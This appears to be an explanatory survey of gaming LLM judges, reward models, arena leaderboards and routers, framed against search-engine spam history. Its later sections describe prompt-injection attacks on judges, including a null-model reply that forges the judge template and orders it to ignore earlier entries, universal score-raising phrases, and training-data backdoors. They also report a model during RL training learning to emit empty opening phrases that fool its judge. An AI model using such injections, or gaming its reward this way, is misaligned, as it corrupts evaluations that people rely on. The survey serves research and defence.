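# Gaming the systems that rank and route language models

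## What are learned rankers and routers, and who gains by gaming them?

A learned scorer is a model trained on examples to give a number to a piece of text, a user's query, or another model. Software then uses the number to show the highest-scoring answer, list models in order of their ratings, or choose which model receives a query. People have built such scorers for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models produce far more answers than people could read and assess. Gaming a scorer means raising its number without improving what the number is meant to measure.

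### Four stand-ins for a costly judgement

A judge is a language model that grades an answer or chooses the better of two. An online course might use one to mark 3,000 short essays each week. The teacher writes a marking scheme, perhaps adds a couple of marked essays as examples, and the judge returns a grade for every essay. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge by two inputs, the samples to be evaluated and a context containing the instructions, criteria and examples. The judge gives an absolute score for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of more than two. Its parameters stay fixed during evaluation, so it receives the marking scheme as text in the prompt, the same way it receives the student's essay.

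A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. An email assistant might draft sixteen replies to a customer's complaint, score them with a reward model and show the user only the top one. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. Developers also use reward models to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

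An arena is a website that ranks whole models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, say for a wedding speech, and sees answers from two models side by side. The models' names stay hidden until the visitor votes for one. The site combines all the votes into one rating per model. The best-known arena, called Arena, started as Chatbot Arena and was LMArena until January 2026.

A router chooses which of several language models will answer a query. A travel company's chatbot, for example, gets thousands of questions about check-in times, which a cheap model can handle, and occasionally a request to plan three weeks in five countries for a family with a wheelchair user. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on a simple and common design. A small model scores each query's difficulty, and queries that score below a threshold go to the cheap model while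 the rest go to the expensive one. The operator tunes the threshold on typical traffic so that only a chosen share of queries reaches the expensive model. Martian, a firm that sells routing as a service, claimed at the time that routing could cut costs by up to 98%.

The teacher could read the essays, and the travel company could send every query to both models and compare the answers. But that would take more time or money than it is worth, so they rely on a scorer's quick estimate instead. The estimate works because certain surface features went together with quality in the examples the scorer learnt from. If longer answers in those examples were usually more thorough, the scorer will reward length. Length is a reasonable guide to quality until somebody notices that padding an answer is easier than making it thorough.

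This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A learned scorer gives a higher grade to both a better essay and a gamed one, so the grade can't be used to tell them apart. Doing that requires a careful reader, which the scorer was meant to make unnecessary.

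### From votes to ratings

An arena needs a rule that turns wins and losses into a ranking. The plain share of votes won will not do, because a model that had mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(θ_A - θ_B)))

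Each prediction depends only on the difference between two models' strengths, so adding ten to every strength would change no prediction. The site fits the strengths by finding the values that make the votes it received most probable. As a result, beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one does.

Leaderboards usually stretch these strengths onto the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess, a comparison that the company itself draws in Arena's *FAQ*. One unit of θ becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, and the formula becomes

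P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(R_A - R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91%.

Gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are nothing like that size. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, reported in March 2026 that Arena's first-ranked model had a win rate of 58% against the twentieth. Solving the formula for the difference in rating gives

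R_1 - R_20 = 400 × log10(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 56 points

Those 56 points are spread over nineteen gaps, so neighbours are about 3 points apart on average, and a 3-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.4%. Chance alone produces differences this large. If a model has 10,000 votes against opponents of about its own strength, its win rate has a standard error of half a percentage point, or roughly 3.5 rating points, which is more than one place. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing under LMArena's policy of September 2025, the standard error is about 11 points, or nearly four places. This is a rough calculation, since real models are not evenly spaced, and Hays and colleagues put the usual count at thousands to tens of thousands of votes per model. Anyone who can raise a rating by ten points can expect to overtake several competitors.

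Arena publishes the uncertainty in its rankings. Since November 2025, it has given every model a unique rank and a "rank spread", the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied. But the list still puts one model first, and a developer advertising a model will quote its rank.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three of the 57,477 votes in a public Arena data set put a different model in first place. The researchers chose the three using the whole data set, which no ordinary voter has, and when they changed votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. The result is therefore a lower bound on the effort needed, and rigging votes on a live site is harder.

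### The same votes in several systems

The Bradley-Terry formula can also compare two answers instead of two models. To build a reward model this way, a developer has a neural network compute each answer's strength, or score, and trains the network to score the answers people preferred above those they rejected. Oyarhoseini and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry models underlie both reward models and leaderboards, and that researchers have also used them to route queries.

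One collection of preference votes can therefore feed all three, and Arena already uses its votes for more than the leaderboard. It drew on more than 5 million of them to build Max, a router that sends each prompt to the model it rates as most capable for that prompt. Arena entered a version of Max in its own anonymous battles under a code name, and Max came first overall with a score of 1500. This is good evidence that Max can predict what Arena's voters like, but weaker evidence that the answers were right, since votes from the same site were used both to train Max and to test it. Arena also reports that Max roughly matched the leading models on fixed benchmarks for which the company had not explicitly optimised it. Developers receive some of the data as well. Under the 2025 policy, LMArena shared conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tested, to help them improve those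 models.

Votes are expensive to collect, so sharing them among a ranking, a reward model and a router makes good use of them. It also means that someone who corrupted enough votes could, in principle, distort all three.

### What a high rank is worth

Arena's growth explains why anyone would game it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena as a side project in 2023 and worked on it with Ion Stoica, a professor there. The project became a company in April 2025, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary. It began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses that September.

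In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that used its evaluations to improve their models. It renamed itself Arena later that month. Angelopoulos told users in *$100M in eight months* that by the end of June the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors, over 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million. The revenue figure projects a recent rate of sales over a year, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that the income depends on how much customers use and does not recur automatically. In October investors paid $200 million for shares at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

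Nearly all of these numbers come from the company, and they reflect the value of Arena itself, not of a place on its leaderboard. The value of a place to a developer is harder to estimate. Hays and colleagues argue that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat arena rankings as a credible and economically relevant sign of quality, and cite examples of each. Several of the laboratories that want high ranks also pay for the evaluations.

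### Who attacks, and what they control

Five groups of people are in a position to game these systems, and each has its hands on a different part.

| Attacker | What they control | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a text | The wording of an essay, a web page, a product description or a model's answer | A higher grade, or the top place in what an AI system recommends |
| Voter | Votes, and the prompts that lead up to them | A better rank for a favourite model, or a worse one for its rival |
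| Developer | Which models enter an arena, in how many versions and when | The publicity, customers and investment that follow a high rank |
| User of a routed service | The wording of a query | An expensive model's answer at a cheap model's price, or damage to the operator |
| Supplier of training data | The examples from which a scorer learns | A scorer with a lasting bias towards whatever the supplier favours |

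The rules permit some of this. The 2025 policy explicitly allowed developers to test several variants of a model under anonymous labels before releasing one. Developers also do not have to aim for first place overall. Hays and colleagues assume that developers want to come first in some class of models, such as those with freely downloadable weights or those below a certain price, because different buyers shop in different classes. That would explain why companies enter models that their own flagships clearly beat.

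The user's clearest motive is money. Shafran and colleagues describe an application that charges X per query, while buying the expensive model directly costs more, Y. The application can afford this if its router sends most queries to the cheap model. A user who gets every query through to the expensive model saves Y − X each time. If X is one cent and Y is five, the user saves four cents a query. That is trivial for one person, but a reseller who did it a million times a day would ruin the operator. An attacker may also have no interest in the answers and only want to run up the operator's bill.

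A supplier of training data acts earliest, before the scorer exists. The honest examples can outweigh the planted ones, but if the planted ones do bias the scorer, the supplier needs no further access, because the scorer will already be biased in the supplier's favor when it scores later texts or queries.

How much the attacker knows about the scorer matters as much as the motive. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the scorer's parameters and can compute privately how each change of wording would move the score. In a black-box attack, the parameters are secret, but the attacker may still be able to send trial inputs and observe the results, or may build the attack on a different scorer, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. An attack transfers if it also works on a scorer other than the one it was built on. Shafran and colleagues test the harder version of transfer, in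 which the attacker sends no trial queries to the target router beforehand.

An attack developed against one scorer may transfer to another, because scorers trained for the same task on similar data are likely to share some mistakes, but transfer is never guaranteed. Commercial operators also seldom publish their scorers' parameters, so a successful white-box attack proves a weakness only in the scorer it was tested on. The danger to a company with a private scorer depends on how well the attack transfers, or on how many trial inputs the company lets outsiders send.

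## What does the history of search-engine spam lead one to expect?

Web search engines have ranked pages since the mid-1990s, and for nearly as long some of the people who write those pages have had a financial reason to cheat. In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a search ranking as a combination of two scores: relevance, which measures how well a page's text matches the query, and importance, which measures how popular the page is regardless of the query. They define spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page a higher relevance or importance score than its true value justifies.

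### Word counts and keyword stuffing

Early engines judged relevance mostly by counting words. The standard formula, TF-IDF, multiplies two quantities for each word that the query and the page share. Term frequency (TF) is the word's share of all the words on the page. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that few pages contain. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, a 30-word page contains "apple" six times, and 4 of the 40 pages in the collection mention apples:

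TF × IDF = 6/30 × 40/4 = 0.2 × 10 = 2

The page's owner can do little about the other 39 pages but can easily type "apple" ten more times. The page then has 40 words, 16 of them "apple", and its score doubles to 4, although a reader learns nothing more about apples.

In one form of keyword stuffing, spammers pasted whole dictionaries into their pages to attract visitors from many different queries. This worked best for rare words, because few other pages competed for them. Spammers hid the extra words by printing them in white on a white background. Some set up their servers to send one page to human visitors and a stuffed page to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages.

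*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) introduced Google, then a prototype at Stanford. Brin and Page reported that attempts to use metadata, the descriptions that authors attach to their own pages, had largely failed because people abused any text that readers would not see. Ranking pages by counting words worked badly even when nobody was cheating. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own home page in the top ten results for its name.

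Brin and Page gave each further repetition of a word less credit, and none beyond a certain count. Spammers also got around filters for repetition by copying news articles and scattering their keywords through the text.

### PageRank and link farms

Authors control the words on their pages, but a link to a page usually comes from somebody else. PageRank, Google's measure of importance, uses those links. Brin and Page describe it through an imaginary surfer who clicks on random links and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it as

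r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 - α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to page p. ω(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping, usually 0.85. A link therefore adds more to p's score if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page has many other links. Because each score depends on other scores, a computer starts with a guess, applies the formula to every page, and repeats this with the new scores until they settle. Gyöngyi and colleagues found that 20 rounds were enough to settle the order of 31 million sites.

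The weak spot is the last term, (1 - α)/N. Every page receives that amount merely for existing, including a page that a spammer made this morning. Call it one unit. Suppose a spammer wants to promote one target page and makes three more pages that link to it. The target's score is then

r = 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 units

The spammer can do better by having the target link back to the three helpers. Most of the target's score then flows out to them and returns. Between them the helpers hold their own 3 units plus 0.85r from the target, so

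r = 1 + 0.85 × (3 + 0.85r), which gives r ≈ 12.8 units

The average page on the web has a score of at most 6.7 units, so four worthless pages are enough to give one of them nearly twice the average. With n helper pages, the target's score is (1 + 0.85n)/(1 - 0.85²), so each extra helper adds about 3.1 units, and a hundred helpers bring the target to 310. This arrangement is called a link farm, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report a proof that no other arrangement of the links gives the target a higher score.

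Links from honest pages add more to a page's score than links from helper pages. If a blog has a score of 100 units and 20 links, each link passes on 0.85 × 100/20 = 4.25 units, as much as five new helpers would add. So spammers posted links in blog comments, slipped them into web directories, and bought expired domains to which other sites still linked. They also built honey pots, pages with useful content such as copies of technical manuals, which attracted honest links and passed the score on through hidden links. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, link farms had been too expensive for most spammers a few years earlier but became very common once domain names and hosting got cheap.

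Google also associated the text of a link with the page it pointed to, reasoning that other people often describe a page more accurately than its author does. This let a crowd decide what someone else's page would rank for. In the best-known "Google bomb", which began in 2003, enough people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography to make it the first result for that phrase.

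PageRank did not keep spammers out of the upper ranks. The best early measurement of this comes from the TrustRank project. Gyöngyi and colleagues took the sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, sorted them by PageRank, and divided the list into 20 buckets with equal total PageRank. The top bucket held 86 sites and the next held 665. The researchers sampled 50 sites from each bucket, and of the 748 they could classify, 135 (18%) were spam. The share was almost 20% in the second bucket and about half in the ninth and tenth.

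### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues based their remedy on the observation that honest authors seldom link to spam, because they have little reason to. If a person checks a few sites and finds them honest, the sites that those sites link to are probably honest too. The sites one link further on are also likely to be honest, but with less certainty.

TrustRank turns this into a score by changing where the bored surfer lands. First, a program picks out sites from which a surfer could reach many others, by running PageRank with every link reversed. A person inspects the best candidates and keeps the honest ones as seeds. The program then runs PageRank again, but now the surfer jumps only to seeds:

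t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 - α) × d(p)

Here d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and 0 otherwise. Brin and Page had already suggested in 1998 that restricting the jumps to chosen pages could make the ranking nearly impossible to manipulate.

The four-page farm now receives nothing just for existing, so if no trusted site links to it, directly or through others, its target scores 0, even with three thousand helpers. To get a link that passes on trust, the spammer has to fool somebody the system trusts. If that link passes on 4.25 units, the loop of links can raise this to about 15.3 units, but extra helpers add nothing.

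It can score spam too high and honest pages too low. In the paper's seven-page example, a spam page scores 0.13, close to a seed's 0.15, because the seed links to it. An honest page with no incoming links scores 0.

To test TrustRank on the real web, the researchers inspected 1,250 sites and kept 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable institution or company. The top five TrustRank buckets contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average. One of the researchers did all the classifying, which the paper notes could have biased the results. A more serious limitation is that the test used a snapshot of the web from August 2003, when nobody had yet heard of TrustRank and spammers had no reason to seek links from the seeds' neighbours. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* therefore shows how well the method sorted existing spam, but not how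 well it would have worked once spammers knew about it. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up from 2006, still found no method for detecting all kinds of spam at once.

### Content farms and borrowed reputations

Around 2010, content farms paid freelancers small sums for passable articles on whatever people were searching for, and sold advertising next to them. The articles had normal sentences, so a filter for stuffed keywords wouldn't catch them. Google's Panda update of 2011 lowered the rankings of sites full of thin or copied material, and its Penguin update of 2012 did the same to sites that stuffed keywords or took part in link schemes.

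Language models have since made passable articles almost free to produce. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, note that search engines were already showing users news websites written almost entirely by AI. They argue that readers can also no longer take a long, thorough article as a sign that someone put effort into it.

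Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced rules against three practices. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain to benefit from the standing it had under its previous owner, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had described nineteen years earlier. Scaled content abuse means producing pages in bulk mainly to rank, whether by people or by software. Site reputation abuse means publishing a third party's material on an established site so that it ranks higher because of the host's reputation. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2024), a trade news site, Google began enforcing the first two rules the week of the announcement and gave publishers until May to comply with the third.

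In November, Google clarified its policy for publishers who wanted to move offending articles elsewhere. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) said that moving them to another established site could repeat the offence, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to cause trouble. The offence lay in borrowing a site's reputation, so analysis of the text alone could not detect it, since the article would read the same in both places.

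### When authors react to the ranking

Textbook ranking methods assume that pages don't change. If they don't, the best policy is to rank pages by how likely they are to satisfy the user. Researchers in competitive search, among them Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel, drop that assumption and treat ranking as a game in which authors rewrite their pages after seeing the results.

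In an invented example, 60% of the people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 40% want the metal. One publisher has a page about the planet, and another has a page about the metal. A search scores 1 point if the page the user wants is in first place, half a point if it is in second place, and nothing if it is missing. Always putting the planet first scores an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 points per search. Tossing a coin for first place scores an average of 0.75, so it is the worse rule if the publishers don't change their pages.

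Now suppose that publishers want to be first as often as possible and can rewrite their pages with little effort. Under the planet-first rule, the metal page never comes first, so its publisher rewrites it to be about the planet and then comes first half the time. Nobody covers the metal any more, and the average drops to 0.6. With the coin, each publisher already comes first half the time and would gain nothing by rewriting, so both subjects are still covered and the average stays at 0.75. The planet-first rule, which was better when pages were fixed, is now worse, even though no publisher has stuffed keywords or built a farm.

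*White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025) draws on contests in which students edited short documents to raise their ranking. The students did not know the ranking formula but saw the results of each round, and they commonly imitated whatever had ranked highest before. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, do the editing, with past rankings in its prompt as hints.

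A bot's score was the number of places its document gained divided by the most it could have gained. Against fixed documents recorded in an earlier contest, two versions of the bot scored 0.24 and 0.34. In a live contest under the same type of ranker, against students who kept editing, they scored 0.10 and 0.05. A drop is to be expected when rivals can respond, but the live contest also used other queries and included some documents that never changed. Although the bots were editing to rank higher, human assessors found 80% of their documents relevant to the query, against about 65% of the students' documents in the same contests.

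### Five expectations

The history suggests what to look for when the thing being ranked is an answer, a query or a language model.

1. Gaming follows money. Commercial (.com) addresses grew from 1.5% of web servers in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, and by 1998 Brin and Page knew of numerous companies that specialised in manipulating search engines. Google bombers mostly wanted to make a joke or a political point, so there are other motives, but money pays for people to keep trying. It tempts operators as well. Brin and Page recall a search engine called OpenText that reportedly sold the top places for particular queries, and that did not survive the uproar.

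2. Each trusted signal becomes a target, even one that engineers mean to use as a defence. When Gyöngyi and colleagues searched for seeds among sites with far-reaching links, they found the top of the list heavy with spam. Spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a catalogue of the web edited by volunteers, and so had the far-reaching links of a good catalogue.

3. Lasting defences use signals that are costly to forge. Anyone can link to their own page a thousand times, but a link from a university requires somebody at the university to add it. The cost can change, however. Cheap hosting made link farms affordable, and language models have done the same for fluent text, so a defence that was sound when text was expensive needs testing again.

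4. Policy draws the line between optimisation and spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count any action that raises a page's rank without improving its true value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) asked whether that would make a spammer of somebody who adds a keyword to the company name in a page's title. Some professional optimisers, for their part, counted only attempts to rank for unrelated queries. Google settles such questions for its own results by writing rules and revising them. A later revision, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* quotes, spells out when a site is closely enough involved in producing an article to call it its own, for example when its own staff write it.

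5. Rankings can stay useful without being clean. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10–15% of the web's content was spam, and people went on using search engines. Most users look only at the first results, so an operator gains most by cleaning the top of the list. TrustRank did this while leaving 31% spam in its eleventh bucket. An acceptable average can still hide failures on particular queries. When Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina were writing, a major engine's second result for "Kaiser pharmacy" was a page from a spam site.

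### Where the analogy is weak

Search companies have kept their ranking formulas secret. Brin and Page complained in 1998 that this had left search technology "largely a black art", and in 2006 AIRWeb, a workshop on web spam, still listed among its topics whether open algorithms can succeed against adversaries. Many judges, by contrast, run on models whose parameters anyone can download. A spammer testing a trick on Google has to publish a page, wait for the crawler and watch what happens, whereas an attacker with a copy of a judge can try a million wordings in private and submit only the best.

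The contrast is not absolute. The GPT-4o bots moved up the rankings without knowing the formula, because they could see earlier rankings. Search engines may also be becoming less secret. Mitra and colleagues note that search companies have begun using language models to label which pages are relevant, and warn that an outsider could run the same or a similar model, reproduce the labels, and adapt a website to them.

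Search-engine operators can also observe what people do with the results. Mitra and colleagues call clicks and similar behaviour part of the "secret sauce" of modern search. If users keep skipping the first result, the operator has evidence against it that doesn't depend on the page's text. A judge that marks essays gets no such evidence unless somebody rereads the essays. But a language model can fake clicks by imitating users, and people click less when they read an AI-written summary instead of a list of links.

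Punishment may be the largest difference from search spam. Google detects violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and it can rank a site lower or remove it altogether. Either penalty is serious because a site's links and reputation take years to build. A student who slips a manipulative sentence into an essay also risks punishment if the school finds it. But someone who submits text through a throwaway account can open another, and when people run a downloaded judge on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they did with it.

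A successful trick against a judge is also easier to reuse than search spam was. A stuffed page had to contain the words of the query it targeted, and a link farm promoted the pages it linked to. One short string can raise a judge's scores for answers to many unrelated questions. Finding the string may take a lot of work, but reusing or sharing it takes almost none. If everybody reuses the same string, an operator can at least block it easily once somebody reports it.

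How well the history of search-engine spam applies depends on the system. It fits AI search closely, since website owners still write the pages and still get customers from the ranking. It fits an arena fairly well, because the operator sees the votes and can remove a model whose developer has a reputation to protect. A company that keeps its judge private, logs every submission and knows its users has most of a search engine's advantages. The history fits worst when a public judge scores entries from strangers, because they can test entries against an exact copy of the judge for as long as they like and may need to succeed only once.

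## How can an answer be written to win over an automated judge?

An automated judge receives its marking scheme and the answer it grades in the same prompt. The operator writes a template and a program pastes each answer into it, so whoever wrote the answer has written part of the judge's input.

In absolute scoring, say from 1 to 5, the operator can get more from the judge than a single grade. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so an operator who can see these probabilities can compute an expected score:

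score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Suppose a judge gives a mediocre essay probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the five grades. The essay scores 3.0. If an added phrase changes the probabilities to 0%, 0%, 5%, 20% and 75%, the same essay scores 4.7.

In comparative assessment, the judge picks the better of two answers. It often favours whichever comes first, so careful operators run the comparison twice, with the order swapped, and average the results.

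An answer inserted into a judge's prompt can work as an instruction, because the model can't reliably distinguish the answer writer's words from the operator's. The answer can also imitate the surface signs of quality that scorers learn to reward. Length and neat formatting are familiar examples, but attackers have found much odder ones.

### Short phrases that raise any score

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a phrase that would raise the score of any text that ended with it. Their program added each word in an English word list to the end of sample texts and kept the word that raised the average score most. It then searched for a second word to follow the first, and so on. The researchers ran this search on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters, with only 40 summaries and 24 chat replies as samples.

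Attaching a four-word phrase, found by a search, was enough to raise an automated judge's scores. On texts that the search had not used, the average overall score rose from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies. Nearly every text with the phrase then ranked first among its rivals.

Comparative assessment was much less vulnerable. The researchers ran a separate search for phrases that would win comparisons, and the best four-word phrase for overall quality raised a summary's average chance of winning from 50% to 51.3%. The largest gain in the four comparative tests was to 57.1%. Their explanation is that absolute scoring lets an attacker look for any odd input that produces a high number, while a phrase that wins comparisons has to work against every possible rival text. Comparison is more expensive, though, because comparing every pair of 16 summaries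 in both orders takes 240 judgements, while scoring them takes 16.

Raina and colleagues also tested the phrases they had found with FlanT5-xl on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, using only absolute scoring. The phrases worked on nearly all the judges for chat replies but had mixed success for summaries. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to the shorter phrases, perhaps because the longer ones had become too specific to FlanT5-xl. All these judges are obsolete now, but the experiment showed that an attacker could develop phrases on a small free model without sending the real judge any trial queries.

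### A reply that replaces the contest

AlpacaEval 2.0 is an automatic benchmark with 805 questions. A judge, by default a November 2023 version of GPT-4, compares a model's reply to each question with a reference reply, and the model's score is its win rate. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models", programs that give the same reply to every question.

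The first attempts used flattery and persuasion, in replies that claimed to be accurate, complete and deserving of a high rating. GPT-4 gave these replies win rates below 1%. A different kind of reply did far better by exploiting the layout of the template.

The template labels the two replies and presents them one after the other. The null model's reply ends its own entry early and includes an instruction to ignore the entries above. It then copies the template's layout to present a forged question, which asks for no output, and two forged blank replies. The real template then resumes with the instruction to pick the best reply. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of the two blank replies, which the forger had labeled as the null model's. When the template listed the null model before its rival, the same text worked by overwriting the rival's entry, so swapping the order did not stop the attack.

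This hand-written reply had a win rate of 76.8%. The researchers then added a meaningless-looking prefix, which they improved by changing tokens at random, querying GPT-4 and keeping the changes that helped. That raised the win rate to 86.5%, when the best verified real model had 57.5%. These are the benchmark's "length-controlled" figures, which correct for the judge's bias toward long replies to stop models from gaming it with length. Because the null model's reply was short, the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

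Zheng and colleagues tuned the prefix on ten questions from a public data set, and their reply also worked on questions they had not used. Their search had queried GPT-4, the judge itself, so the reply did not have to transfer to an unfamiliar judge. With versions of the reply adapted to each benchmark's template, the null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another comparative benchmark, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which uses absolute scores. Both scores were above the best verified results for real models.

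Anybody who opened the submission would have seen that it was nonsense, and the researchers described their work as mainly a proof of concept. Still, the result qualifies Raina and colleagues' finding about comparisons, because the null model's reply removed the rival answer from the comparison instead of having to beat it, as their phrases did.

### Giving the judge orders

The null model is an elaborate case of prompt injection, which means putting text in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The simplest injection is a command telling the judge to ignore its instructions and award a particular score.

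Al Masoud and colleagues, who reviewed 45 studies of judges and security, distinguish attacks that corrupt a judge during training from attacks that act through its input afterwards. As an example of the second kind, they describe a 2025 experiment by Maloyan and Namiot, which tried four kinds of injection on five judges and four tasks. The attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time on average against open models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The highest success rate was 73.8%, against Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. That attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful strings. On every judge, a plain command succeeded more often than one of the more elaborate techniques.

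Strings built on one open model worked on another 50–63% of the time. Attacks on the judge's own instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks in the submitted text, but the person writing an answer cannot normally access those instructions.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 25.3–45.7% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from 200 trials per model. It uses the same named attacks and reports nearly the same figures, so it probably describes the same experiments and should not count as a replication.

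The survey also covers JudgeDeceiver, a 2024 method that uses a judge's gradients to optimise the injected text. Its success rates were 89–99%. An attacker needs the parameters of some judge, so the method is best suited to attacking open judges.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test and covers 15 attacks and 13 judge models. The attacker controls only the submitted answer. The researchers generated deliberately poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and measured whether an attack improved the judge's verdict. The most effective attack combined several injection tricks in one fixed template and needed no search. In a translation task with four judges, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored an answer on its own and 51.1% of the time when the judge compared answers.

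The two percentages measure different things. In absolute scoring, an attack succeeds if it raises the score at all beyond what the change in content justifies. In a comparison, the poor answer has to beat the reference answer, and the rate also includes cases where the judge would have picked the poor answer without any attack. The result is consistent with Raina and colleagues' conclusion that comparison is the safer format, but the gap between 94.6% and 51.1% is a poor measure of how much safer it is. In a smaller test with one judge, adding a third candidate made it clearly harder for the attacked answer to come first.

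The success rate also depended on the kind of task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the poor answer beat the reference in 74.0% of comparisons for summaries of computer code and 69.6% for summaries of text, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Answers in those subjects are clearly right or wrong, whereas a judge of summaries has to weigh fluency against completeness. But even in mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral 7B.

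Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked a commercial judge that Alibaba Cloud offers through a public interface. The standard attacks had limited effect, but combining an optimised answer with a long suffix raised the judge's scores substantially. The researchers reported the problem to Alibaba. Their attack is better evidence of a practical risk than most laboratory results, because they had no access to the judge's parameters and the judge already had some protection.

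An answer can also exploit a weakness that someone planted in the judge during training. Al Masoud and colleagues describe BadJudge, an attack in which a supplier of training data teaches the judge to associate a trigger, such as a rare word or a certain sentence structure, with high grades. Poisoning 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score.

### Blank answers that pass as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered their attack when a training run went wrong. They were using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model practises on questions with known answers. A judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's attempt, and replies YES if the attempt matches the reference and NO otherwise. Each YES earns the model a reward.

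In this run, the model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learnt to write only an opening phrase of the sort that announces a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding it. The attack arose through trial and error during training, without anyone designing it.

The researchers then picked ten strings with no content. Four were a blank space and three single punctuation marks. The other six were phrases or headings that normally come before a worked answer, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the complete answer to about 18,000 questions from five sets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder school mathematics (MATH), competition mathematics (AIME) and two collections covering general subjects. None of the strings answers a question, so every YES is an error and the false-positive rate is the share of YES verdicts. The prompt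 for general-purpose judges required a NO if the attempt was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

Qwen2.5-72B answered YES to one English phrase that announces a line of thought on 67–91% of questions, depending on the question set, and Llama 3 70B did so on 73–91%. Commercial models made this mistake much less often on average but still failed badly in some cases.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate, all strings and sets | Highest rate for one string on one set |
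|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
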